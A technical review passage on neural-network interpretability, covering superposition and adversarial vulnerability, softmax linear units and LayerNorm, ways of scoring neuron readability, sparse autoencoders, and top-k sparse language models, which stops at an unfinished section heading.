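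In language models, some apparent polysemanticity comes from words that have more than one meaning. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about money and in sentences about rivers might compress two concepts, or it might just detect the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared pairs of sentences that shared a word with different meanings and pairs that shared a meaning with different words. They used 407 ambiguous words and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, sharing a word produced more similar MLP activations than sharing a meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared a word and 0.076 for pairs that shared a meaning.

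Ait Hou and Hwa then looked at neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic in GPT-2, a small language model. For inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated such a neuron shared a word form. Sparse autoencoders had the same problem, with 18–36% of their active features blending different senses of a word. But when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the score for word detectors, only 6.5–10.4% of the flagged neurons lost their polysemantic label. They call this correction conservative, so word forms probably explain somewhat more polysemantic neurons than this, but there is no sign that they explain most of them.

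Barez and colleagues conclude that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, since they have several possible causes. Neither does the success of sparse autoencoders, which can find interpretable features even in a layer without superposition.

### How interference helps an attacker

Suppose a target feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other features. An attacker raises each of the 100 by 0.1. The length of this change is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2} = 1$, and it moves the reading of the target by

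$$100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$$

The target feature now appears fully present, although the attacker never changed it directly. Where a feature's overlap with the target is negative, the attacker lowers that feature, so that all 100 changes raise the target's reading. If the changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel and the reading would typically move by 0.1. A bias that removes small false readings gives little protection, since a bias of −0.1 still leaves a reading of 0.9.

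The same arithmetic makes a neuron with thousands of small weights vulnerable to adversarial examples. On ordinary inputs, few of the 100 features are active together, so the interference stays small. Training minimises the average error, so it does little to reduce interference from a combination of features that natural data almost never contains.

By the same argument, vulnerability should grow with the square root of the number of features per dimension. If $n$ directions of length 1 are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the squares of any feature's overlaps, including its overlap of 1 with itself, add up to $n/m$. The most effective change of length 1 then moves that feature's reading by $\sqrt{n/m}$. In the example above, the sum is $1 + 100 \times 0.1^2 = 2$, which corresponds to two features per dimension. Without superposition, the sum is 1, and the only way to change a reading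 is to change the feature itself.

Elhage and colleagues tested this link in their toy model by changing inputs by up to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. Their first attacks, which used gradients, often failed on very sparse data, where the ReLU neurons were off 99% of the time. This was another case of gradient masking, so they derived the best attack on each feature from the weights instead.

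Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition could explain several other facts about adversarial examples. Robust networks would be less accurate because they represent fewer features, and easier to interpret because those features overlap less. Adversarial examples would transfer between networks that arrange their features in similar ways. But the researchers hesitate to extend the explanation to real networks, since other theories also account for adversarial examples.

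### Changing superposition and robustness in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with stronger attacks and also tested the reverse direction. They trained 30 models that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. The training data varied in sparsity across models, from features that were always active to features active 10% of the time. Their main attack added a little noise and then took one gradient step, which avoided the masked gradients.

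Vulnerability again rose with superposition, with a correlation of about 0.99 for the original type of attack. The one exception was a drop in vulnerability when the features formed antipodal pairs, which suggests that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Changing the sparsity also changes the data on which the models are attacked, so this experiment alone doesn't isolate the effect of superposition.

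Adversarial training provides a better comparison because the original data stay the same. Gorton and Lewis trained a second set of models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models were more robust and had fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined in detail, the average interference between features was about half as large in the robust model. Many robust models were also less vulnerable than expected from their remaining superposition. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar effect, but they needed attacks 80% as large as the input to remove superposition completely.

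Gorton and Lewis's printed formula for features per dimension appears to contain an error. It divides $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared weights, by $n$, which they define as the number of features, 100. Elhage and colleagues measure dimensions per feature as $m/\lVert W\rVert_F^2$, where $m$ is the number of hidden dimensions, so the inverse should divide by $m$, which is 20 here. A stored feature has a length of about 1, so $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ is roughly the number of stored features. If a model stores all 100, the printed formula gives 1, which would mean no superposition, while dividing by 20 gives the correct value of 5. The error rescales every value by the same factor, so it would not affect the correlation.

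Unlike toy models that reconstruct their input, the model in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) performs a small classification task. The correct class is the one with the largest total evidence, so the researchers could recompute it after every attack and tell whether the attack had fooled the network or changed the correct answer. The network compressed $k$ classes into $m$ dimensions. Superposition formed even without an activation function, because a classifier is right as long as the correct class scores highest, and it can tolerate interference in the other scores. Removing an activation function therefore doesn't always prevent superposition.

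For this network, they proved that the best way to raise the score of class $k$ above that of class $j$ is to change the input in proportion to

$$W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ is the compressing matrix and $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the directions that read out the two classes. The formula tells the attacker to change the evidence for unrelated classes too, by an amount that depends on how their directions overlap with $w_k - w_j$. Attacks that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. The result was almost the same when they added a ReLU and biases to the output.

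They also separated superposition from capacity by varying the number of classes per dimension and the number of dimensions independently. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robustness falls steadily along each row, where capacity is constant. In a separate test with one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempts produced a change to the input that fooled the network without also changing the correct answer.

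Shared interference also explained why attacks transfer between networks. When inputs were independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When Stevinson and colleagues made neighbouring classes tend to appear together, the networks arranged their classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

### Why robust training might drop features

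Adversarial training could reduce interference by making a network rearrange its features or represent fewer of them. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) argues that the network represents fewer features. The argument builds on Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who proposed that classifiers rely partly on "non-robust" features, which predict the label on clean data but can be reversed by a small perturbation. If adversarial training discards these features, fewer remain to share the available dimensions.

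Elimadi used the same toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The 70 weak features represented non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly these 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

This clean result follows almost directly from the design. The attack's budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1 with these settings, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker could erase or imitate any weak feature with a fifth of the budget, so storing it was of little use. Elimadi also chose the sparsity range because adversarial training consistently dropped more features there. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but real features probably don't divide into two groups with a thirtyfold difference in strength.

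Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more than the remaining ones, which tended to form antipodal pairs. The printed formula for this comparison uses $WW^\top$, which describes the 20 hidden dimensions, but the overlaps between features are in $W^\top W$. If the code uses the printed formula, the measurement doesn't support the claim.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers can't set the sparsity of a real network's features or read their directions from the weights, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of ResNet-18 models that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different perturbation budgets. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition,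 since the activations of a layer with fewer and less crowded features should be easier to write as a short sum of feature directions.

They could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training may concentrate a layer's variation in fewer directions, which would let a short sum capture more of it even when no features overlap. It is also somewhat unclear which network was used. The paper gives the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are those of ResNet-50, while ResNet-18 has stages a quarter as wide.

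Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder entries became active. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under FGSM. In earlier stages, PGD raised the count by 12–39%. An attack that works through interference should activate many features at once, so these increases fit the hypothesis. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may activate extra entries on any unusual input.

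Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness. Stevinson and colleagues came closer by training vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the final classification, which let them control how much the ten class directions overlapped. To test whether attacks used the resulting interference, they predicted from the overlaps how each PGD attack (with a budget of 2/255) should affect the eight classes that were neither its source nor its target. They then compared the prediction with the attack's actual push on those classes at the input.

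| Dimensions before classification | Average overlap of classes | Correlation with predicted attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Where classes overlapped heavily, attacks followed the interference closely. A ResNet-50 showed the same trend while its clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%, so the pattern doesn't depend on a loss of accuracy. The trend also appeared in a transformer without a narrow layer, where stronger weight decay reduced the effective number of dimensions used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

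Robust accuracy is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The average overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, much less than clean accuracy did. Of the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to 15%. Reducing interference between classes changed which attacks worked but did not make the network much harder to attack.

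Stevinson and colleagues interpret the flat robust accuracy differently. As the layer narrowed, clean accuracy fell, and accuracy on blurred and noisy images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%. Because robust accuracy stayed flat, they argue that adversarial vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that superposition is the cause. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly points out that their attack formula doesn't by itself establish where the vulnerability comes from. The experiment did not control the features in earlier layers, which may still have interfered in every version of the network. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

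Bereska and colleagues found more direct evidence against a simple link. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. They adversarially trained a range of networks and counted effective features with their autoencoder measure. The number as much as doubled on tasks with two classes, but often fell on tasks with ten, by up to 60%. The change also depended on network capacity. Networks with a single layer of eight neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost features and later layers gained many.

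Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network adds features that help it resist attacks if it has spare capacity, and loses features if it doesn't. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, since sorting images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes is demanding for a small network. It would also fit the toy models, which have far more features than dimensions.

Their measure counts features but doesn't measure how much their directions overlap. A wide network might therefore gain features during adversarial training while reducing the interference that an attacker can use. The results are evidence against the idea that representing more features always makes a network less robust, but they don't settle whether interference makes it less robust.

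These studies changed superposition through the data, the width of a layer or the training method. None replaced a classifier's activation function with one that reduces superposition and then attacked the network. In toy models, the activation function can change superposition, and superposition can make a network vulnerable, but researchers have tested these effects only separately.

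## Softmax linear units in language models

The best-known attempt to make neurons readable by changing the activation function is the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in *Softmax Linear Units* in June 2022. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of neurons that people could quickly explain from about 35% to about 60%, with almost no loss in performance. But the models performed well only with an extra normalisation step, which probably allowed other features to remain in small activations that the study did not inspect. Anthropic's researchers later lost confidence in their measure of readability and turned from changing architectures to decoding trained networks with sparse autoencoders.

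### How SoLU favours single neurons

GELU is approximately $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$, so the factor that multiplies each neuron's input depends only on that input. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with the softmax, which compares all the neurons in the layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The factors add up to 1 across the layer, so a large input to one neuron shrinks the others' factors. The table shows this effect in a layer of four neurons.

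| Input | SoLU output | Length kept by SoLU | Length kept by GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 95% | 100% |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 25% | 84% |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) | 46% | 99% |

SoLU preserves a signal on one neuron but removes three quarters of a signal spread evenly over four. The proportion removed is the same for a stronger spread signal, so the vector (2, 2, 2, 2) keeps only a quarter of its length even though it is as long as (4, 0, 0, 0). If a feature matters to the model's predictions, training can therefore pass it through the layer more strongly by giving it its own neuron. The last row shows large values suppressing small ones, an effect that neuroscientists call lateral inhibition.

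Real layers have thousands of neurons, so neurons suppress one another more strongly. Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons and all but one have an input of 0. If the remaining neuron has an input of 4, its output is less than 2% of that input. For the output to be half the input, the input must be about 8.

### The performance cost and LayerNorm

In preliminary experiments, SoLU on its own seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The loss in performance was greater for larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss.

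Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm is a standard operation that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \frac{y - \mathrm{mean}(y)}{\mathrm{std}(y)}$$

Layer normalization usually also applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Adding layer normalization after the SoLU removed the performance penalty. The researchers trained SoLU models and GELU baselines with 10 million to 50 billion parameters, and converted each difference in loss into an equivalent difference in model size. Every SoLU model performed like a baseline between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. At 50 billion parameters, the figure was 1.01.

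Scores on seven language and knowledge benchmarks were also similar overall, although SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. SoLU models took less than 1% longer to train. The researchers had not tuned the training settings for SoLU, so these results may slightly understate its performance. But only the SoLU models had the extra LayerNorm, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would also have helped GELU models.

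The recovery in performance has two possible explanations. Elhage and colleagues added LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, and this may explain much of the recovery. If 3,072 neurons have equal inputs, SoLU multiplies each input by 1/3,072, so the layer contributes almost nothing until something enlarges its output. Elhage and colleagues later suspected that LayerNorm also restored superposition. They regard the loss and recovery of performance as only circumstantial evidence that superposition is useful to language models.

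### The blinded study

To compare interpretability, Elhage and colleagues sampled 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from its GELU baseline at each of five sizes, from 1 layer to 64. They added 60 neurons from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, making 660 in total. Members of the research team evaluated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes reading about 20 passages on which it was strongly active. They marked it as interpretable if a single rule, such as "the word 'apple'" or "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

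| Model | GELU | SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

The 16-layer model with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between its GELU and SoLU counterparts, so the extra LayerNorm alone seems to account for part of the gain.

With 60 neurons per model, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A gain of 25 points at each of four model sizes is very unlikely to be chance. But the gain at 64 layers is only five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance.

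Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank. They suggest that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which people may fail to recognise in two minutes. That would explain the fall for SoLU, but we might then expect the baseline to fall too, and it barely changed. Alternatively, something about training very deep models may weaken SoLU's effect. The larger models also applied the softmax and LayerNorm separately to blocks of neurons on different processors, although this seemed to make little difference in informal tests.

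The evaluators also differed in their ratings of baseline neurons. One rated only about 20% of them interpretable, while the other two rated about 40% interpretable. All three rated about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. The stricter evaluator was less willing to ignore small activations. The difference in ratings might mean that SoLU has a larger effect under a stricter standard, but Elhage and colleagues are reluctant to conclude much from it.

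SoLU also helped the team explore layers that they had struggled to understand. In early layers, they found neurons that assemble tokens into words, such as one that responds to "ing" after the token "Trend". Other early neurons each respond to the word "die" in only one language, either German, Dutch or Afrikaans. A neuron in the middle layers responds to numbers that count people. Late neurons turn words back into tokens, such as one that responds to "st" and makes "rag" more likely to come next, as in "stragglers".

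In a one-layer model, a neuron's output feeds almost directly into the prediction, so researchers can check such an interpretation against the neuron's effect. For example, one neuron responded to base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. Its output weights made random mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely, as expected for a base64 neuron. The team did not systematically compare these findings with GELU models, so the examples show what SoLU neurons can look like but not how common such neurons are.

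### How LayerNorm can hide features

The evaluators looked at the neurons' values after SoLU but before LayerNorm, while the rest of the network receives the values after LayerNorm. This matters because LayerNorm ignores the overall size of its input. Multiplying every entry by a positive number $c$ multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation by $c$, so the factor cancels. The softmax divides every neuron's value by the same sum, which cancels in the same way:

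$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}\left(\frac{x\,e^{x}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}\right) = \mathrm{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

A model that applied $x\,e^x$ to each entry separately, in place of SoLU, would compute the same predictions, apart from the effects of rounding and the tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero. The softmax denominator therefore changes only the intermediate values that researchers inspect.

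The combined operation still amplifies strong inputs more than weak ones, because $x\,e^x$ rises steeply. Doubling an input from 2 to 4 makes it about 15 times larger, whereas GELU's output only roughly doubles. But LayerNorm also scales a weak, spread-out signal back up when nothing stronger is present. For example, in a layer of eight neurons, suppose feature A puts an input of 4 on neuron 8, and feature B puts an input of 2 on each of neurons 1 to 4, so both input vectors have a length of 4.

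| Active feature | Neurons | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 8 | 3.55 | 2.65 |
| | 1–7 | 0 | −0.38 |
| B only | 1–4 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| | 5–8 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Both | 8 | 2.51 | 2.63 |
| | 1–4 | 0.17 | −0.29 |
| | 5–7 | 0 | −0.50 |

After SoLU, feature B is so weak that someone reading the strongest activations would miss it. LayerNorm then rescales the output to the same length whether A or B is active. B's neurons end up 2 above the idle ones when B is active alone, but only 0.21 above them when A is also active. Elhage and colleagues suspect that real SoLU models also have some features that line up with neurons and dominate whenever present, and others that are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when the dominant ones are absent.

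To look for hidden features, the team examined texts that activated neurons at many levels, before and after LayerNorm. Neurons that seemed interpretable activated on many more unrelated texts after LayerNorm, especially at low levels. One researcher studied a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they describe parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit this pattern. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm.

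This matches what hidden features would produce, but the check was informal, and the researcher knew which examples came from which side of LayerNorm. LayerNorm also enlarges meaningless small values when no feature is strong, so an unrelated example doesn't show that the network uses the activation.

Testing that requires removing activations and measuring the effect on predictions. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, using an open one-layer SoLU model. They took the weakest tenth of activations before LayerNorm, removed the corresponding values after it, and looked for cases where the loss rose sharply. They found no distinct group of weak but important activations. They also looked for tokens on which the layer had a large effect without any neuron standing out. LayerNorm enlarged the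 activations for these tokens no more than for random tokens.

These results are weak evidence against hidden features. The team did the work at a hackathon, warned that it might contain errors, and considered the question unresolved. A feature spread over many neurons may also have little effect through any one of them.

If LayerNorm does restore hidden features, a stricter remedy is to set weak activations to exactly zero so that LayerNorm cannot enlarge them. Barez and colleagues see the problem as a reason to constrain the network more globally, for example by making most of its weights zero.

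### Problems with measuring readability

In a note added to the paper later, Elhage and colleagues became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely, particularly for models designed to make strong activations interpretable. SoLU is such a design, so its neurons could have scored well in the study because their strongest activations were easier to interpret, even if they still had other meanings at lower activations, as neurons did in the toy models of superposition.

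The evaluators also saw few counterexamples. A neuron that responded to only some mentions of music could look like a general music neuron in the passages that activated it most strongly. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs better than they could without it, which the SoLU study did not do.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the bias towards strong activations. They divided each neuron's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. An evaluator who did not know what he was rating scored how consistent and specific the examples were, and whether the neuron's effect on the output fitted the explanation. In an ordinary one-layer ReLU model, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the evaluator could not suggest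 what it represented. In the earlier study, about a third of ordinary neurons were rated interpretable. The models and scoring rules differ, but the contrast suggests that the choice of examples can greatly affect the ratings.

Language models can rate far more neurons than people can. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation of each neuron from examples of its activity. A model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched. OpenAI reports that training models with different activation functions improved the scores. This gives some independent support to the idea behind SoLU, although the scores have similar weaknesses. Bricken and colleagues point out that the scores came from a mixture of the strongest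 examples and random text. Most neurons of interest are inactive on random text, so the test mainly checks whether an explanation separates strong activity from none.

An explanation can also score highly and be inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited GPT-4's explanations for GPT-2 XL, a model with about 300,000 neurons. Even among the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 scored as well explained, the explanations had a precision of only 0.64, meaning that more than a third of the inputs that should have activated a neuron according to its explanation did not.

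Even a perfect record of a neuron's activity doesn't settle what should count as one meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa showed that some neurons that look polysemantic are only detecting a word. A neuron that detects "bank" in any sense could pass the SoLU study, which accepted a single word as a rule for when a neuron fires, yet a standard score could label it polysemantic. Automated explanations can also miss this distinction. One sparse autoencoder feature was automatically labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". It responded similarly to different senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs, which is far too often for such a specific meaning.

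### Open SoLU models

Neel Nanda, a core contributor to the SoLU paper, later trained and released small SoLU and GELU models. He also published the 20 text samples that most strongly activated each neuron, so other researchers could study SoLU without Anthropic's models.

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) chose a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer because they expected its neurons to be easier to interpret. For each strongly activating text, their program finds the shortest passage that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then replaces important tokens with likely alternatives to see which ones also activate the neuron, and combines the results into a graph. For example, one neuron responds to "everyone" after "except". Processing all 18,432 neurons took about 48 hours on one graphics processor. The graphs predicted activations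 better than simple lookup tables did, but both the graphs and the tests came from each neuron's 20 most strongly activating examples, so they provide little evidence about the weak activations where hidden features might be.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for a drawback of SoLU that benchmark scores might miss. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, training only a linear layer between them. If the early layers provide the information that the later ones need, the combined model should predict text well. The models had three and four layers, and the larger had 13 million parameters. At every layer tested, feeding a SoLU model's representations into a GELU model gave a higher loss than the reverse.

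Difficulty training the connecting layer doesn't seem to explain this, since joining two identical SoLU models worked better than joining two identical GELU models. Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces the effective capacity of a layer, so its representations contain less useful information. If so, SoLU may have a drawback even when overall performance is equal. But their models were thousands of times smaller than Anthropic's largest, and they caution that the result may not hold at larger scales. Neither project repeated the blinded comparison of SoLU and GELU neurons.

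### From new architectures to sparse autoencoders

Anthropic continued to look for architectures without superposition after SoLU. Bricken and colleagues describe the most extreme architecture, in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. This made superposition impossible, because features couldn't combine across neurons, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain why with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The input always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each determines a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. If it responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two. Language models train on cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to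 the correct token:

| The neuron responds to | Average cross-entropy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A | $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$ | 0.5 |
| A and B | $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ | 0.5 |

Cross-entropy is lower for the polysemantic neuron, while squared error, summed over the four probabilities, is the same for both neurons. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes cannot make language models fully monosemantic. A sparse autoencoder minimises squared error when it reconstructs a network's activations, so its training doesn't reward merging features in the same way.

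The argument holds only if the model has fewer neurons than features. With four neurons instead of one, each feature could have its own neuron and the model would make no errors. The experiments suggest that real models do have too few neurons, but neither the example nor the experiments rule out a partial improvement like the one reported for SoLU.

Bricken and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In the dictionary they studied most closely, which had 4,096 features, the median feature scored 12 for interpretability, compared with 0 for the median neuron. They considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to reducing the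 loss. A dictionary with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%.

The features remained less clear at low activations than at high ones. One responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. Arabic script accounted for 98% of the tokens at the feature's strongest activations and 25% at its weakest. Sparse autoencoders therefore reduce the problem that undermined the SoLU study but do not remove it.

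*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) independently reached similar results, finding that autoencoder features scored higher on average than neurons in automated tests of interpretability. Autoencoders can also analyse a model that a company has already trained, which avoids Elhage and colleagues' worry that companies would not accept a worse model in exchange for readable neurons.

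More recent work questions whether ordinary neurons are as unhelpful as this shift implied. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) looked for the smallest set of units that makes Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They replaced all other units' activations with their averages and checked whether the model still preferred "are" to "is" after "The parents". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost fully, so the neuron circuits were about as small as those built from autoencoder features.

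Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the MLP layer's output after the final projection, where there is no privileged basis. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a more accurate estimate of each unit's influence closed most of the remaining gap. Llama uses SiLU, which its designers did not choose for interpretability, so a special activation function isn't always necessary to find compact circuits. But a small circuit can still contain polysemantic neurons, because the test measures only what they do in one task.

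## Keeping only the k largest activations in a language model

K-winners-take-all, or top-k, sets all but the $K$ largest activations in a layer to zero, whereas SoLU only shrinks the weak ones. Top-k failed as a defence against adversarial examples, but it has done better at making neurons readable. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used it to train a small language model whose neurons scored 0.866 on an automated readability test, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss. The sparse model needed layers eight times as wide, and nobody has yet shown that such extreme sparsity works in a large model.

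### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

The Sparse Transformer has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, and each MLP layer has $M$ times as many neurons. The layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x))$$

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models, with $M$ between 1 and 64 and $K$ set to 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. They focused on the model with $M = 32$ and $K = 8$, in which 8 of a layer's 8,192 neurons are active for each token, so an average neuron is active on about one token in a thousand.

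The layer's output is a sum of at most eight vectors, one for each active neuron. This discourages spreading a feature over several neurons, since a feature that uses four of them takes up half the available places. It also discourages giving a neuron two meanings. A neuron that responds to both loud noises and planning adds the same vector to the output in either case, and only seven other neurons can correct the result, compared with hundreds in a dense layer. The large width also matters because it provides enough neurons for features to have their own. Bricken and colleagues' models, which activated one neuron at a time, did not have enough neurons for this.

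This layer removes a feature that puts weak values on many neurons, whereas SoLU might preserve it. The layer sets those values to zero, so later rescaling can't recover them. But the cutoff is relative, so a weak value still passes if it is among the eight largest. A neuron's meaning can therefore still be less clear at low activation. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising. At about a tenth of its peak, it also responds to the word "It" in a sentence about how foolish it was to throw away a telephone.

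### Scoring the neurons

To measure readability, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each model. For each neuron, GPT-4o-mini read the passages that activated the neuron most strongly and wrote a description. Using only that description, it tried to sort 20 new passages, ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. The score is the average accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active neurons | Score | 95% interval |
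|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | No limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The dense model of the same width is the best control for the effect of top-k. Widening the dense model from 1,024 to 8,192 neurons raised the score by 0.06, and adding top-k raised it by another 0.20.

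The test may still make sparse neurons seem more interpretable than they are. Its active passages were chosen in proportion to activation strength, which favours strong responses, the same bias that undermined the SoLU study. A neuron that fires on one token in a thousand is also likely to respond to something absent from the inactive passages, so even a vague description may distinguish the two groups. The test would be harder if the inactive passages closely resembled the active ones.

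Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons from the sparse model at several levels of activation and identified a specific concept for each. One responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", and another to the moral at the end of a story. They did not do the same for the dense models.

### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns a probability of 98% to "eat". To find which neurons produce this prediction, Korznikov and colleagues ranked them by their effect on the probability, then searched for a small set that could reproduce it. They found 11 neurons that preserved 96% of the original probability when every other MLP neuron was set to zero. Setting only those 11 to zero reduced the probability to a fifth, while removing 11 random neurons barely changed it.

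Some neurons in the circuit respond to words such as "something", one represents hunger, and later ones make "eat" more likely. Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely, which supports this interpretation.

For 15 of 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons preserved 95% of the continuation's probability, and the median size was 12. These small circuits are not always necessary, though. After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left 91% of the word's probability. The prompts were also easy to continue, with the model giving each continuation a probability above 80%.

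The circuits are small partly because so few neurons are active. The model has 40,960 MLP neurons, but at most 40 are active for each token, or roughly 400 activations over a ten-word prompt. Arora and colleagues found that ordinary models can also have compact circuits. Korznikov and colleagues do not report circuits for their dense models, so it is unclear how much top-k reduced circuit size.

### Compressing readable neurons into polysemantic ones

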